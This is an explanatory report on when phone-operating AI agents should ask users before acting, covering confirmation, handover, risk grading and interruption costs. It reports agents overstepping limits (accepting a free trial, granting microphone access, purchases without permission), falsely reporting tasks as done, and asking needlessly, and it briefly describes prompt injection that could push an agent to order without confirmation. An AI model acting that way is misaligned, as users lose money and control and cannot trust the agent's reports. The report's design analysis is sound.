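# When a phone-operating AI agent should ask its user before acting

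## How phone agents work and the ways they can involve the user

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), by reading the screen and tapping, swiping or typing as a person would. On a phone, it can carry out everyday instructions in ordinary apps. Given "order dinner for four, under $60, delivered by seven", for example, the agent opens a food-delivery app, finds a restaurant and fills a cart. The instruction leaves out details such as what the four people want to eat, and some of the taps spend money. At each such point, the agent can decide alone or involve the user. If it decides too much alone, it may order the wrong dinner, but if it asks about everything, the user would have been quicker ordering by hand.

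### The loop

A GUI agent works in a loop. It receives a picture of the screen and picks one action, the phone carries out that action, and the agent receives a picture of the changed screen. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UIAnchor*, a study of why phone agents fail, write one turn of the loop as

⟨Sₜ, I⟩ → Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁

where I is the user's instruction, Sₜ the screen at step t, Aₜ the action and Sₜ₊₁ the screen that results. Most agents go through three stages within a turn. *Parsing* finds the elements on the screen that respond to touch, such as buttons, text fields and icons. *Planning* picks the next thing to do. *Execution* turns that choice into a low-level command, such as a tap at a given pair of coordinates. Some agents read a text description of the interface, of the sort that screen readers for blind users rely on, in place of the picture. Zhou and colleagues work from the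 picture because the description can be missing or unreliable.

Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant preinstalled by the phone maker requests a session to operate up to six apps. Android shows the user a permission dialog and then runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text.

Asking the user fits into the same loop. In *VeriOS* (2025), a design for agents that operate phones and computers, ASK is one of the actions the model can output, alongside clicking and typing. At each step, the model first classifies the situation. It must act if the situation is normal and ask if it falls into one of several untrustworthy types. Once the user answers, the model must act and cannot ask a second question at the same step. This prevents the agent from asking repeatedly, but it also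 means the agent cannot follow up on an unclear answer.

### Why a screen differs from a programming interface

Software can also operate an app without reading its screen, through a programming interface, which is a set of functions that the app's developer offers to other programs. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes both methods. With AppFunctions, a developer offers specific capabilities as functions that an agent can find and run. Computer Control lets the assistant operate the screen without the developer adding anything to the app.

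Whether an agent calls an app's functions or taps its screen affects how it can decide when to ask. Suppose a delivery app offers a function called "place order", which takes a list of dishes, an address and a price. A designer can attach a rule such as "always confirm first" to that function, and the rule will apply to every call. An agent using the screen sees only a button, whose label may not reveal its effect. "Continue" opens a summary page in one app and charges the card in another. The agent has to work out what a tap will do before it can tell whether the tap needs the user's approval.

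Many buttons have no text. In the harder tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested, the targets measured less than 100 by 100 pixels, or about 5 mm across. When they sorted the failures of two small open-source models, 59% came from picking the wrong element, click or action, and the other 41% from poor planning, trouble with apps or running out of steps. They caution that larger models may fail differently. After an app update moves the checkout button or adds a page about tips between the cart and the payment, a route that used to work can lead somewhere else. Some messages, such as a brief notice that a dish has sold out, can vanish between screenshots.

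### Phone agents on sale in late 2026

The most widely available phone agent is Google's Gemini, whose screen automation began in March 2026 with six apps for food, coffee and rides. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that the list of permitted apps on current Android phones had reached 114 by 12 November. The list includes Microsoft Word and Outlook, although Gemini cannot yet operate them. Google requires the user's explicit consent before an agent may automate an app. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, reported that the feature was available on Google's Pixel 10 and 11 and a handful of recent Samsung phones. Gemini repeated an old coffee order and added groceries to a cart, with "a bit of back-and-forth", and left the final payment to Singh.

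In China, ByteDance's assistant Doubao operates apps on the nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone that went on sale on 16 September 2026. Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, describes the function as a beta that uses simulated taps for multi-step and cross-app tasks. App makers can refuse to let Doubao operate their apps, and Doubao has promised to respect a refusal, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Hsiao (2026) judged in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that most apps did not yet allow the agent to operate them. Popa (2026) reported in *China is rebuilding the smartphone around AI agents* that Honor and StepFun showed similar devices in July.

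Apple's Siri AI instead reaches other companies' apps through App Intents, functions that developers expose. EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) dates the developer preview to 3 November. Some other assistants with Android apps, including Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta Muse, run on their own virtual machines rather than on the phone's hardware, according to Grush's *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (2026).

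### The dinner errand, step by step

Suppose the user asks for dinner at a quarter to six. The table shows one possible run, with invented prices. Some rows combine several taps.

| Step | On the screen | The agent's action | What the agent could ask or tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Opens a food-delivery app | "Which delivery app?", if the phone has two |
| 2 | A pop-up advertising a discount | Closes it | Nothing |
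| 3 | The app's front page, with the office as delivery address | Switches the address to home | "Change the delivery address to home?" |
| 4 | A search bar | Types "Thai" | "What kind of food, and does anyone have an allergy?" |
| 5 | Restaurants with delivery times | Opens one that promises 40 minutes | "Which of these restaurants?" |
| 6 | The menu, with a switch between delivery and pickup | Leaves the switch on delivery and picks a set meal for four, $46 | Nothing |
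| 7 | A choice of spice levels | Picks "medium", then adds spring rolls, $8 | "How spicy?" |
| 8 | The cart: $54 of food and $9 of fees, $63 in all, with an offer of free delivery for members | Removes the spring rolls, which brings the total to $55 | "Drop the spring rolls, or go over $60?" |
| 9 | The checkout page: $55, arriving about 6:35 | Taps "Place order" | "Place this order for $55?" |
| 10 | A page from the bank that demands a security code | Stops | "Please enter the code yourself" |
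| 11 | The order-tracking page | Ends the loop | The restaurant, the total and the arrival time |

In one real order, Siddiqui asked Gemini for food from a nearby restaurant on the Indian app Zomato. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, picked a portion size and put it in the cart. A free dessert also ended up in the cart. Gemini then stopped and asked Siddiqui to pay.

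### Questions, confirmations, handovers and reports

A *clarification request* is a question about what the user wants. The agent asks because it is missing a fact that the user can supply, and the answer changes what it does next. The questions about cuisine, restaurant and spice at steps 4, 5 and 7 are clarification requests. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* gives other examples from Gemini, which asks about drink size and store location.

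In a *confirmation request*, the agent asks the user for permission to carry out a specific action it has already chosen, for example, "Place this order for $55?" Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* mentions messages to a driver and changes to a delivery address as actions for which Gemini aims to get the user's confirmation. A yes or no gives the agent little information beyond whether to proceed, so the request protects the user only if they check what the agent is about to do.

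The same step can call for a clarification request or a confirmation request, depending on what the agent has already decided. At step 8, the agent might ask whether the user would rather remove the spring rolls or spend $63, which is a clarification request. If it has already decided to remove the rolls and asks permission, it is making a confirmation request, and a user who would happily have paid the extra $3 may never learn that this was an option.

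In a *handover*, the agent stops and the user does a step themselves, as with the bank's code at step 10. Gemini may hand over when a task involves entering passwords or payment details, signing in, creating an account, or finalizing a transaction. Google tells users to type passwords and payment details directly into the app and never into the chat with Gemini. So a Gemini user would take over at step 9, review the checkout page and pay.

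In a *report afterwards*, the agent tells the user what it has done. This doesn't interrupt the user, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake. It is often enough for a search. When Singh asked Gemini whether Uber's prices to the airport were unusually high, it listed the fare for each type of car and said that none included a surge. For a dinner order, a report helps only while the restaurant will still accept a cancellation. Google also warns that Gemini can declare a task done when it is not, so a report with the order number is more useful than a bare claim of success.

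### From approving every step to reviewing the result

Designers can combine these in very different amounts, from having the user approve every step to letting the agent work alone and show the user only the finished result.

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a phone agent that outputs an action and a confidence score at each step, and calls for help when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from its minimum to its maximum takes the agent from never asking to always asking.

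Their pilot experiment, which used 350 instructions from awkward situations such as ambiguous requests and unexpected pop-ups, gives an idea of how much guidance can help. A small model working alone got 59% of the steps right and completed 17% of the tasks. An agent that received guidance at every step got 87% of the steps right and completed 62% of the tasks. The guidance came from another AI model, GPT-4o, so the experiment measured the value of good advice but not the burden on a person of giving it. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so these success rates may not reflect current products.

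Tasks fail more often than steps because a task usually needs all of its steps to go right. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability sⁿ. For the eleven steps of the dinner errand, 95% reliability per step gives 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, and 99% gives about 90%. Real runs can do better or worse than this. An agent may notice a mistake and undo it, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a single wrong tap can also take it to an unintended page, where it carries on, mistaken about which page it is on.

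Approving every step would catch some of these slips but interrupt the user eleven times for one dinner. Cheng and colleagues call human intervention at each step impractical, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns of a bottleneck that cancels the gains from automation. A user who reviews only the result gives the task almost no attention, but discovers a mistake only after the wrong food has been paid for and delivered.

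Most products fall in between. Gemini on the phone may show an action plan for the user to confirm or change before it starts. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes a related web browser agent that lists its tasks so the user can confirm or decline them one by one or all together. The same approach would work on a phone, though a small screen leaves less room for the list.

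Users can also step in without being asked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) separates *monitoring*, where people follow the agent's actions or review the outcome, from *intervention*, where they step in to help. Gemini supports both, with a live view of its progress and buttons to stop it or take control. But watching constantly takes up the attention that delegating the errand was meant to save. *Calm Agent* (2026) therefore addresses periods when the user is mainly busy with something else. It ties the agent's requests to a view of the task that the user can also open at any time to check or adjust the work.

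### Acting alone too often, and asking too often

*Over-execution* is acting alone on a step where the agent should have asked the user. Cheng and colleagues use the term for agents that run fully autonomously without properly assessing their own confidence, but this report applies it to single steps. At step 8 of the errand, the cart total is $63 and the app offers free delivery to members. Suppose the agent accepts a free trial of the membership without asking, which removes a $5 delivery fee and brings the total to $58. The agent has followed the instruction to keep dinner for four under $60, but it has also signed the user up for a subscription that will start charging next month.

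*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) illustrates the same mistake with an alarm clock. A user tells a phone agent to set a morning alarm, and the clock app requests microphone access so that the user can turn off alarms by voice. The alarm does not need this access, but the agent taps "Allow" to dismiss the dialog, and the app keeps the access until someone revokes it. In both cases the agent completes the task, so a test that checks only whether the alarm was set or the dinner ordered would miss the error.

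*Over-soliciting* is asking the user about a step that the agent would have done correctly alone. At step 6, the menu has a switch between delivery and pickup. An agent that stops to ask which one the user wants is over-soliciting, because the instruction contains the word "delivered" and the switch is already set to delivery. Google warns on its help page that Gemini may ask the user to take over a step it can normally do, and that it may also complete a purchase without permission.

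The definition of over-soliciting is awkward at step 9. If everything in the cart is right, asking the user to confirm the $55 payment counts as over-soliciting, because the agent would have paid correctly without asking. Most designers would still want the agent to ask, because it has to choose before it's clear whether the request is needed, and if the order is wrong, the user would lose $55 and a dinner.

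## Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

In the dinner errand, a wrong tap on the checkout page loses the user $55 and a meal, while a wrong tap on the spice-level page gets the guests a milder curry than they would have liked. Designers can work out much of how serious a mistake would be before the agent runs, because that depends mostly on the action and much less on which model takes it.

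### What an action on a phone can change

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple and the University of Washington, gives a detailed list of such effects. The researchers drafted a taxonomy, then took it to 12 experts in language models, AI safety and interface understanding over four workshop sessions. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and discussed which actions it should check with them first. The final taxonomy has ten general categories, divided into about 35 narrower ones.

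The draft had three grades of reversibility: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. Experts at the workshops pointed out that some actions can be undone only for a limited time, as in messaging apps that let the sender retract a message for only two minutes. Others get harder to undo at each stage. A shopper can cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action may also leave something behind, such as a confirmation email. The experts also added a category for effects on other people, since someone who has read a message can't unsee it.

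Two more categories matter because an agent may repeat an action or misread its result. *Idempotency* concerns what happens when someone repeats an action. Saving a file twice does no harm, but an agent that taps "Place order" again because the page was slow may order the same meal twice. *Execution verification* concerns whether the user can tell that an action worked. In the researchers' example, a phone fails to turn off a garden watering system and the owner finds out from the water bill.

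### Five questions and three responses

Ten categories are too many to weigh at every tap. A designer can reduce them to five questions and grade each answer.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, in a tap or two | With some effort, before a deadline, or with traces left behind | Only if someone else agrees, or not at all |
| Does it cost money? | No | An ordinary purchase, or a free trial that charges later | A large purchase, or a transfer that no shop can refund |
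| Does it affect other people? | No | Someone gets a message or has to do something | Someone could come to harm, lose money or be embarrassed |
| Does it disclose private data? | No | Details that the errand needs, or access that the user can revoke | Passwords, security codes, health or identity records |
| Does it change an account or setting? | No, or only the display | A setting that stays changed | Opening, closing or securing an account |

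The agent responds according to the highest grade. If every answer is graded low, it acts alone. If the highest grade is medium, it asks the user to confirm. If any grade is high, it hands over to the user. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because several low grades could hide a high one. For example, deleting an account costs no money and discloses nothing, but the user may never get it back.

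A tap's grade depends on what the tap does, not on the button's label. If "Continue" might either open a summary or charge the card, and neither the designer nor the agent can tell which, it gets the same grade as a button that charges the card.

| Action | Undo | Money | Other people | Private data | Account or setting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Thai restaurants (step 4) | low | low | low | low | low | Acts alone |
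| Switch the delivery address to home (step 3) | low | low | low | low | medium | Asks, at the latest on the checkout page |
| Add or remove spring rolls (steps 7 and 8) | low | low | low | low | low | Acts alone |
| Accept a free trial of the membership (step 8) | medium | medium | low | low | medium | Asks |
| Place the $55 order (step 9) | medium | medium | medium | medium | low | Asks |
| Enter the bank's security code (step 10) | medium | medium | low | high | low | Hands over |
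| Tell the driver which door to use | medium | low | medium | medium | low | Asks |
| Let a clock app use the microphone | low | low | low | medium | medium | Asks |
| Post a photo of the guests | medium | low | high | medium | low | Hands over |
| Send $500 to a friend | high | high | medium | low | low | Hands over |
| Delete the delivery account | high | low | low | low | high | Hands over |

The new address has no effect until the agent places the order, so the agent can wait and show it in the same request as the $55. The free trial can't wait, because it starts as soon as the agent accepts it.

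Some grades depend on facts that aren't on the screen. If one of the four guests has a nut allergy, a wrong dish could put them in hospital, so the order moves from medium to high. Timing also matters, because the $55 order is easy to cancel for a few minutes but much harder once the kitchen has started cooking.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent and its tests, raises three of the same concerns. Its benchmark must include tasks that involve money, private data or irreversible changes, even if such tasks make up only a small share of the total. Without them, an agent that acts regardless of the request would score too high.

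### How well models judge the effects of a tap

An agent will encounter apps that its designer never graded, so it would help if the model could grade unfamiliar buttons itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had 15 people operate virtual iPhones with test accounts and record 250 sequences of actions. They told the participants to look for things that users would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI. Annotators then rated each sequence by how involved they would want to be. "Minimal" meant that the agent could go ahead, "moderate" that they would want to confirm the action or see a summary, and "significant" that they would want to do it themselves. These ratings correspond to the three responses in the table above. The annotators set aside 41 incomplete recordings and rated 27% of the rest minimal, 49% moderate and 24% significant.

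Five models then predicted the ratings. GPT-4 did best, matching the human rating 58% of the time when it worked from screenshots and its prompt included the taxonomy, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is a weak result, since a program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49%.

Accuracy in judging reversibility ranged from 47% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since the first two human annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The models also tended to overrate the significance of actions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing the history of an empty calculator as significant. An agent that made such errors would interrupt its user unnecessarily.

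These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Later work has tried to build the missing skill directly. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a system that predicts what an action will change before the phone carries it out. The system describes the change in words instead of predicting what the next screen will look like, because safety usually depends on what the action does and not on how the result looks.

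In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a model small enough to run on a phone to check each action against what the user had authorized. They tested it on 210 recordings that end in a violation, such as a transfer to the wrong person, each paired with a harmless version of the same operation. Before training, the model caught 64.5% of the violations but stepped in too early 58.6% of the time. After training, it caught 76.2% and stepped in too early 5.2% of the time. The improvement was mostly in needless interruptions, and the trained model still missed about a quarter of the violations. Each check took about 4.7 seconds on a phone chip, which adds up over a long errand.

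The same researchers ran into the "Continue" button problem with money transfers, where "Send" may complete the payment or only open a confirmation page. They judged that a small model doesn't know enough about individual apps to tell which, and that teaching it about each app wouldn't help with new ones. So they accept a warning in both cases.

### What Google, OpenAI and ByteDance require

Companies that sell agents mostly handle these decisions with fixed rules. Gemini hands sign-ins and payments over to the user, asks the user to confirm messages and address changes, and has safeguards meant to make it decline tasks that may break Google's policy on prohibited uses. Google's launch post shows a notification that reads "I've prepared your order" and has a button that opens DoorDash.

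Google promises on an online store page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, that Gemini never spends the user's money or finalizes a booking until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. But the help page mentioned in the previous section warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, and it makes the user responsible for the result.

OpenAI's closest product to a phone-operating agent is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which operates websites on a remote computer. Users can start it from a phone, but it doesn't operate the phone's own apps. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks in the chat before making a payment or booking, and before other actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. Users sign in through a secure form that hides the username and password from the model. By default,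 the agent also asks before it visits a new website, and permission to visit a site doesn't cover important actions there.

Gemini hands the payment over to the user, while ChatGPT asks for confirmation and then pays. A Gemini user sees the shop's own checkout page, including anything the agent misread. A ChatGPT user has less to do, but gets the request in the chat and has to look at the browser to check it against the page. Either rule could work on a phone, but a handover is safer while agents still misread screens.

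OpenAI's rules have also changed quickly. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's page, the cloud browser could not sign in or pay, so tasks that required either one stopped. By November it could do both. AARP reported that an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. The reasoning behind the rules has changed less. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for a still earlier agent, sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, using a purchase of the wrong shoes as an example.

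ByteDance set limits similar to Google's. When its Doubao assistant appeared on an earlier phone, the nubia M153, in December 2025, the team said the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The company then announced further limits on using the assistant in banking, payment and other financial apps, and on using it to collect points and rewards (China Daily, 2025). Several widely used apps had already restricted the assistant. According to Lawfare, banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's, which left openings for fraud.

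The restriction on collecting rewards protects the companies that give them out, not the user, who might be glad of the points. A designer who thinks only about how a mistake would harm the user wouldn't come up with this rule, and asking the user before acting wouldn't replace it.

### Gemini's rules in everyday use

In Singh's November 2026 test of Gemini on a Pixel 10, the most helpful rule was that Gemini leaves the final payment to the user. Because of this rule, Singh told readers they needn't worry about the AI emptying their account "just yet".

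The rule about app access seems less useful. Users have to grant permission in a pop-up for each app they want Gemini to use. A user who lets Gemini use a grocery app doesn't yet know what it will put in the cart. Google's settings offer "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", so a user can choose to be asked on every errand or never.

Singh complained mainly about the back-and-forth over groceries and a repeat coffee order, not about the stop at checkout. But that stop is least useful for the coffee, because Singh had bought it a few weeks before. In Siddiqui's Zomato order, the stop gave the user a chance to notice an unrequested free dessert before paying.

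In a review that appears in TechYes' *Gemini task automation uber doordash hands on*, Allison Johnson of The Verge used Gemini for five days, and it never placed an order by itself. Johnson called stopping before the order "the only sane way to use this feature right now" and didn't mind the extra work. One teriyaki order took about nine minutes, but the finished orders needed very few corrections. When Gemini failed, it was usually in the first minute or two, because the app needed location permission or had the wrong delivery address. Those steps involve private data and settings, so a rule that covers only payment would not have helped with them.

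All this evidence comes from three reviewers and a modest number of orders. Their experience suggests that people accept a stop before payment, but doesn't show how often the stop prevents a loss.

### Are fixed rules enough?

Fixed rules are predictable. A user who knows that Gemini stops at checkout can put the phone down until then, and a tester can check whether it stopped. The rules also apply when the agent is confident but wrong. An agent that has confused the office with the user's home still has to stop before it pays.

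This matters even more when someone is trying to trick the agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, message or app for the agent to read. Google warns that such text could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. An attacker might fool the model with a hidden note that the user has already approved the purchase, but a block outside the model would still apply.

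However, a written rule is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. If the model has to recognize the checkout page, the rule fails whenever the model doesn't. OpenAI's policy for Operator required safeguards for purchases, including explicit confirmation for certain actions. Even so, the agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, as Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported, according to AARP. The July version of the cloud browser had a firmer safeguard because it accepted no login details and could not complete payments. The bank's security code at step 10 of the dinner errand works similarly, provided the agent can't read the user's text messages.

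Fixed rules are also crude. An "always ask before paying" rule produces the same prompt for a $5 coffee and a $500 flight. If most of the prompts are about coffee, the user may stop reading them before one about a flight appears. But a rule can take the amount into account. Google's agentic checkout, which buys a product from a shop on the user's behalf, is meant to complete the purchase only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. Spending caps, covered in a later section, apply the same idea to purchases the user hasn't seen yet.

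A dollar amount doesn't help with taps that cost nothing at the time. The free trial at step 8 costs $0 today, and the microphone permission never costs anything. A rule that checks for words such as "pay" and "buy" misses both. One expert in workshops that Zhang, Schoop and colleagues ran had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. The expert didn't notice at first, and the change affected the lessons for a long time.

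Adding more rules to fix this can make the list too broad. Zhang, Li and Chen criticize an earlier safety checker, OS-Sentinel, for marking risk at steps as early as opening an app. A model trained on such labels will block harmless tasks that begin the same way. It is better to apply the rule only to the step that does the damage, such as accepting the trial.

Fixed rules therefore work best as a minimum. The model may add a request when it suspects that an unlisted button does something serious, but it may not skip a request that the rules require. A model that exaggerates the danger will ask the user an unnecessary question, while one that misses a danger will still have to stop before payment. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* supports asking when in doubt, on the grounds that acting without needed confirmation is usually worse than pausing to ask.

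For the dinner errand, such a minimum would cover the free trial, the payment and the bank's code, but not the cuisine, the restaurant or the spice level. Getting one of those wrong does little harm compared with a stolen password, but mistakes are likely because the instruction doesn't specify them. Whether the agent should ask about them depends on both how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

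## Calculating when a question is worth the interruption

An agent that types "Thai" into the search bar may have guessed wrong, and the guests may mind a lot or hardly at all. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz showed how to combine the chance of a wrong guess and how much it would matter in one calculation. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step, and Horvitz used the calculation to decide whether the software should act, open a dialogue with the user, or do nothing.

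### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or leave the user alone.

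Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. The table gives invented values, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting has an expected value of g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0, which is g. Doing nothing is worth 0.5g + (1 − g), or 1 − 0.5g. Asking is worth 0.9 whether or not the user wants the appointment. LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected value, so it should do nothing when g is below 20%, act when g is above 90%, and ask in between.

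Both thresholds depend on the user's situation. A question bothers users more when they are concentrating on something else. If the value of asking falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 40% and 80%. If that value falls below two-thirds, LookOut should never ask. The other values change too. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and less on a large screen, where a calendar needn't cover their work. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

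### A rule for delegated errands

LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted help at all. A user who asks an agent to order dinner for four clearly wants help, and doing nothing would leave them without a meal. At most steps the agent therefore chooses only between acting and asking, so it needs only one threshold. LookOut also estimated the chance that its help was welcome, whereas p is the chance that the agent's intended action is wrong, so a higher p favors asking.

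Suppose a wrong action costs the user L. If the agent acts alone, the average cost is

pL

If the agent asks for confirmation, the user pays c every time, in time and attention. The user stops a share q of the wrong actions, the catch rate, and lets the rest through. So asking costs, on average,

c + (1 − q)pL

Asking is cheaper when c + (1 − q)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to

qpL > c

The agent should therefore ask when p is above c/(qL), its asking threshold. The LookOut table leads to the same rule. Its penalty is 0.1 for a question and 1 for an unwanted action, so with a perfect catch rate the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 10%, or equivalently, when it is less than 90% sure.

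Suppose answering takes ten seconds and the user values their time at $36 an hour, or one cent a second. Then c is $0.10. These values and the losses in the following examples are illustrative.

If a wrong dinner order would cost the user $30 after a partial refund, and the user catches every mistake, the threshold is 0.10/30, or 0.33%. The agent should ask unless it expects to get fewer than one order in 300 wrong. If the user catches only half the mistakes, the threshold doubles to 0.67%. A careless user should get fewer questions because each one helps them less. For a $0.20 mistake, such as the wrong dipping sauce, the threshold is 50% even if the user catches every mistake. If they catch only half, it reaches 100%, so asking is never worthwhile.

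The rule assumes that the user loses nothing more after catching a mistake. If correcting it causes a further loss k, the rule should use L − k instead of L. Someone who has to choose a new restaurant gains less from catching the error than someone who only has to change a dish.

### When the user refuses a correct action

People also turn down actions that were right. They misread the request, tap the wrong button, or don't see it until the restaurant has closed. Let r be the chance that the user refuses or fails to approve a correct action, and V the value they lose as a result. The action is correct with probability 1 − p, so asking now costs

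c + (1 − q)pL + (1 − p)rV

Comparing this with pL gives a new threshold:

(c + rV)/(qL + rV)

Suppose having dinner arranged is worth $10 to the user beyond the price of the food, and the user wrongly refuses 1% of requests. With the $30 loss and a perfect catch rate, the threshold rises from 0.33% to 0.66%. If there is a 10% chance that the request goes unanswered until it's too late, the threshold is about 3.5%. The risk of getting no answer can therefore matter far more than the ten seconds the user spends answering.

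### Questions about what the user wants

A confirmation request can only stop an action, while a clarification request can lead the agent to a better one. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for agents that talk with users, calculates a question's worth by estimating how much the answer would improve the agent's choice. It takes the average value of the agent's best choice after hearing an answer, across the answers the user might give, and subtracts the average value of its best choice given what it believes now. The agent asks the question with the highest worth after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's worth exceeds its penalty. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work in decision theory from 1956 and 1966.

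Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the guests want Thai food, and that the wrong cuisine would spoil $5 worth of enjoyment. Asking saves 40% of $5, or $2, on average and costs $0.10. But if only one restaurant can deliver by seven, the answer can't change the order, so the question is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no information value if its answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are.

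### What experiments show about the cost of an interruption

Ten seconds is enough to read a short request and tap an answer. People lose more time afterwards finding their place in what they were doing. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment at Cardiff University in which people worked through a seven-step task on a computer. Even after a five-second interruption, they took longer than usual on the next step.

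In three experiments reported in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) had people program a video recorder while a second task kept interrupting them. People took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. The researchers think an unfinished goal fades from memory while the person attends to something else, unless the interruption leaves them free to keep it in mind. A yes-or-no question about a price should therefore delay the user's return to their task less than one that sends them through a menu.

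Even a notification that the user doesn't open slows them down. In *Attention hijacked*, Fournier, Fournel and colleagues showed smartphone-style notifications to people who had to name the color of a printed word while ignoring what it said. A notification slowed them for about seven seconds, but they kept working, so they lost less than seven seconds to each one. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports that the 180 students were in three groups. Blurred pop-ups with nothing to read slowed people too, but the delay was greatest for those who believed the messages came from their own phones. A message about the user's own dinner would probably affect them the way those messages affected the students.

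Interruptions are much more disruptive in the middle of a task than between tasks. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or filling in a form, and a second set of tasks lasting about 20 seconds each. Half the people got the second set in the middle of the main tasks, and half got it between them. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Both groups did the same work, so the difference came from the timing.

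Time alone doesn't fully measure the burden of an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer emails while a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Leaving out the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20 minutes when interrupted, compared with 23 when not. They wrote shorter emails and made no more errors. But they rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 without interruptions, and reported more frustration and effort. A designer who counts only the user's minutes will therefore set c too low.

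The wording and purpose of a question matter as well. "How many people is this for?" is a poor question from an agent whose instruction says "dinner for four", even if the user can answer it quickly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the attention questions demand by counting one unit for each question. It adds up to one more unit if the question is hard to read, and up to another if it isn't worth asking, for example because the agent could look up the answer. An AI model decides how much to add. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time, not counting ties.

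### When the user has turned to something else

A user who is watching the agent work can answer a question with little disruption. But Gemini runs apps in the background so that the user can do something else, and its question may arrive in the middle of a message or a game.

Leiva, Böhmer and colleagues (2012), in *Back to the App*, offer the closest measurements for phones. They analyzed app logs from 3,611 Android users and compared how long each person used an app with and without an interruption. Not counting the interruption itself, sessions averaged 34 seconds longer when the user switched to another app and came back, and 43 seconds longer when a phone call interrupted them. The spread was wide, with standard deviations of 41 and 66 seconds. Because the study was observational, it can't show that the interruptions caused all of the extra time. Longer sessions are more likely to be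 interrupted, so some of these sessions may have been long anyway.

On desktop computers, the delays can be much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the work of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After turning to an email or instant-message alert, people took eight to ten minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. They needed another 11 to 16 minutes to resume the task properly. They spent much of this time reading other mail and visiting other programs, though they would have done some of this anyway. Phone users can get sidetracked in the same way, since they may see their other notifications when they go to tap the agent's.

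The table shows how much this affects the threshold. The second row adds the 34 seconds for an app switch to the ten seconds for answering. In the third, the user loses ten minutes in all. Time is worth $36 an hour throughout.

| The user's situation | c | $30 loss, all mistakes caught | $30 loss, half caught | $0.20 loss, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
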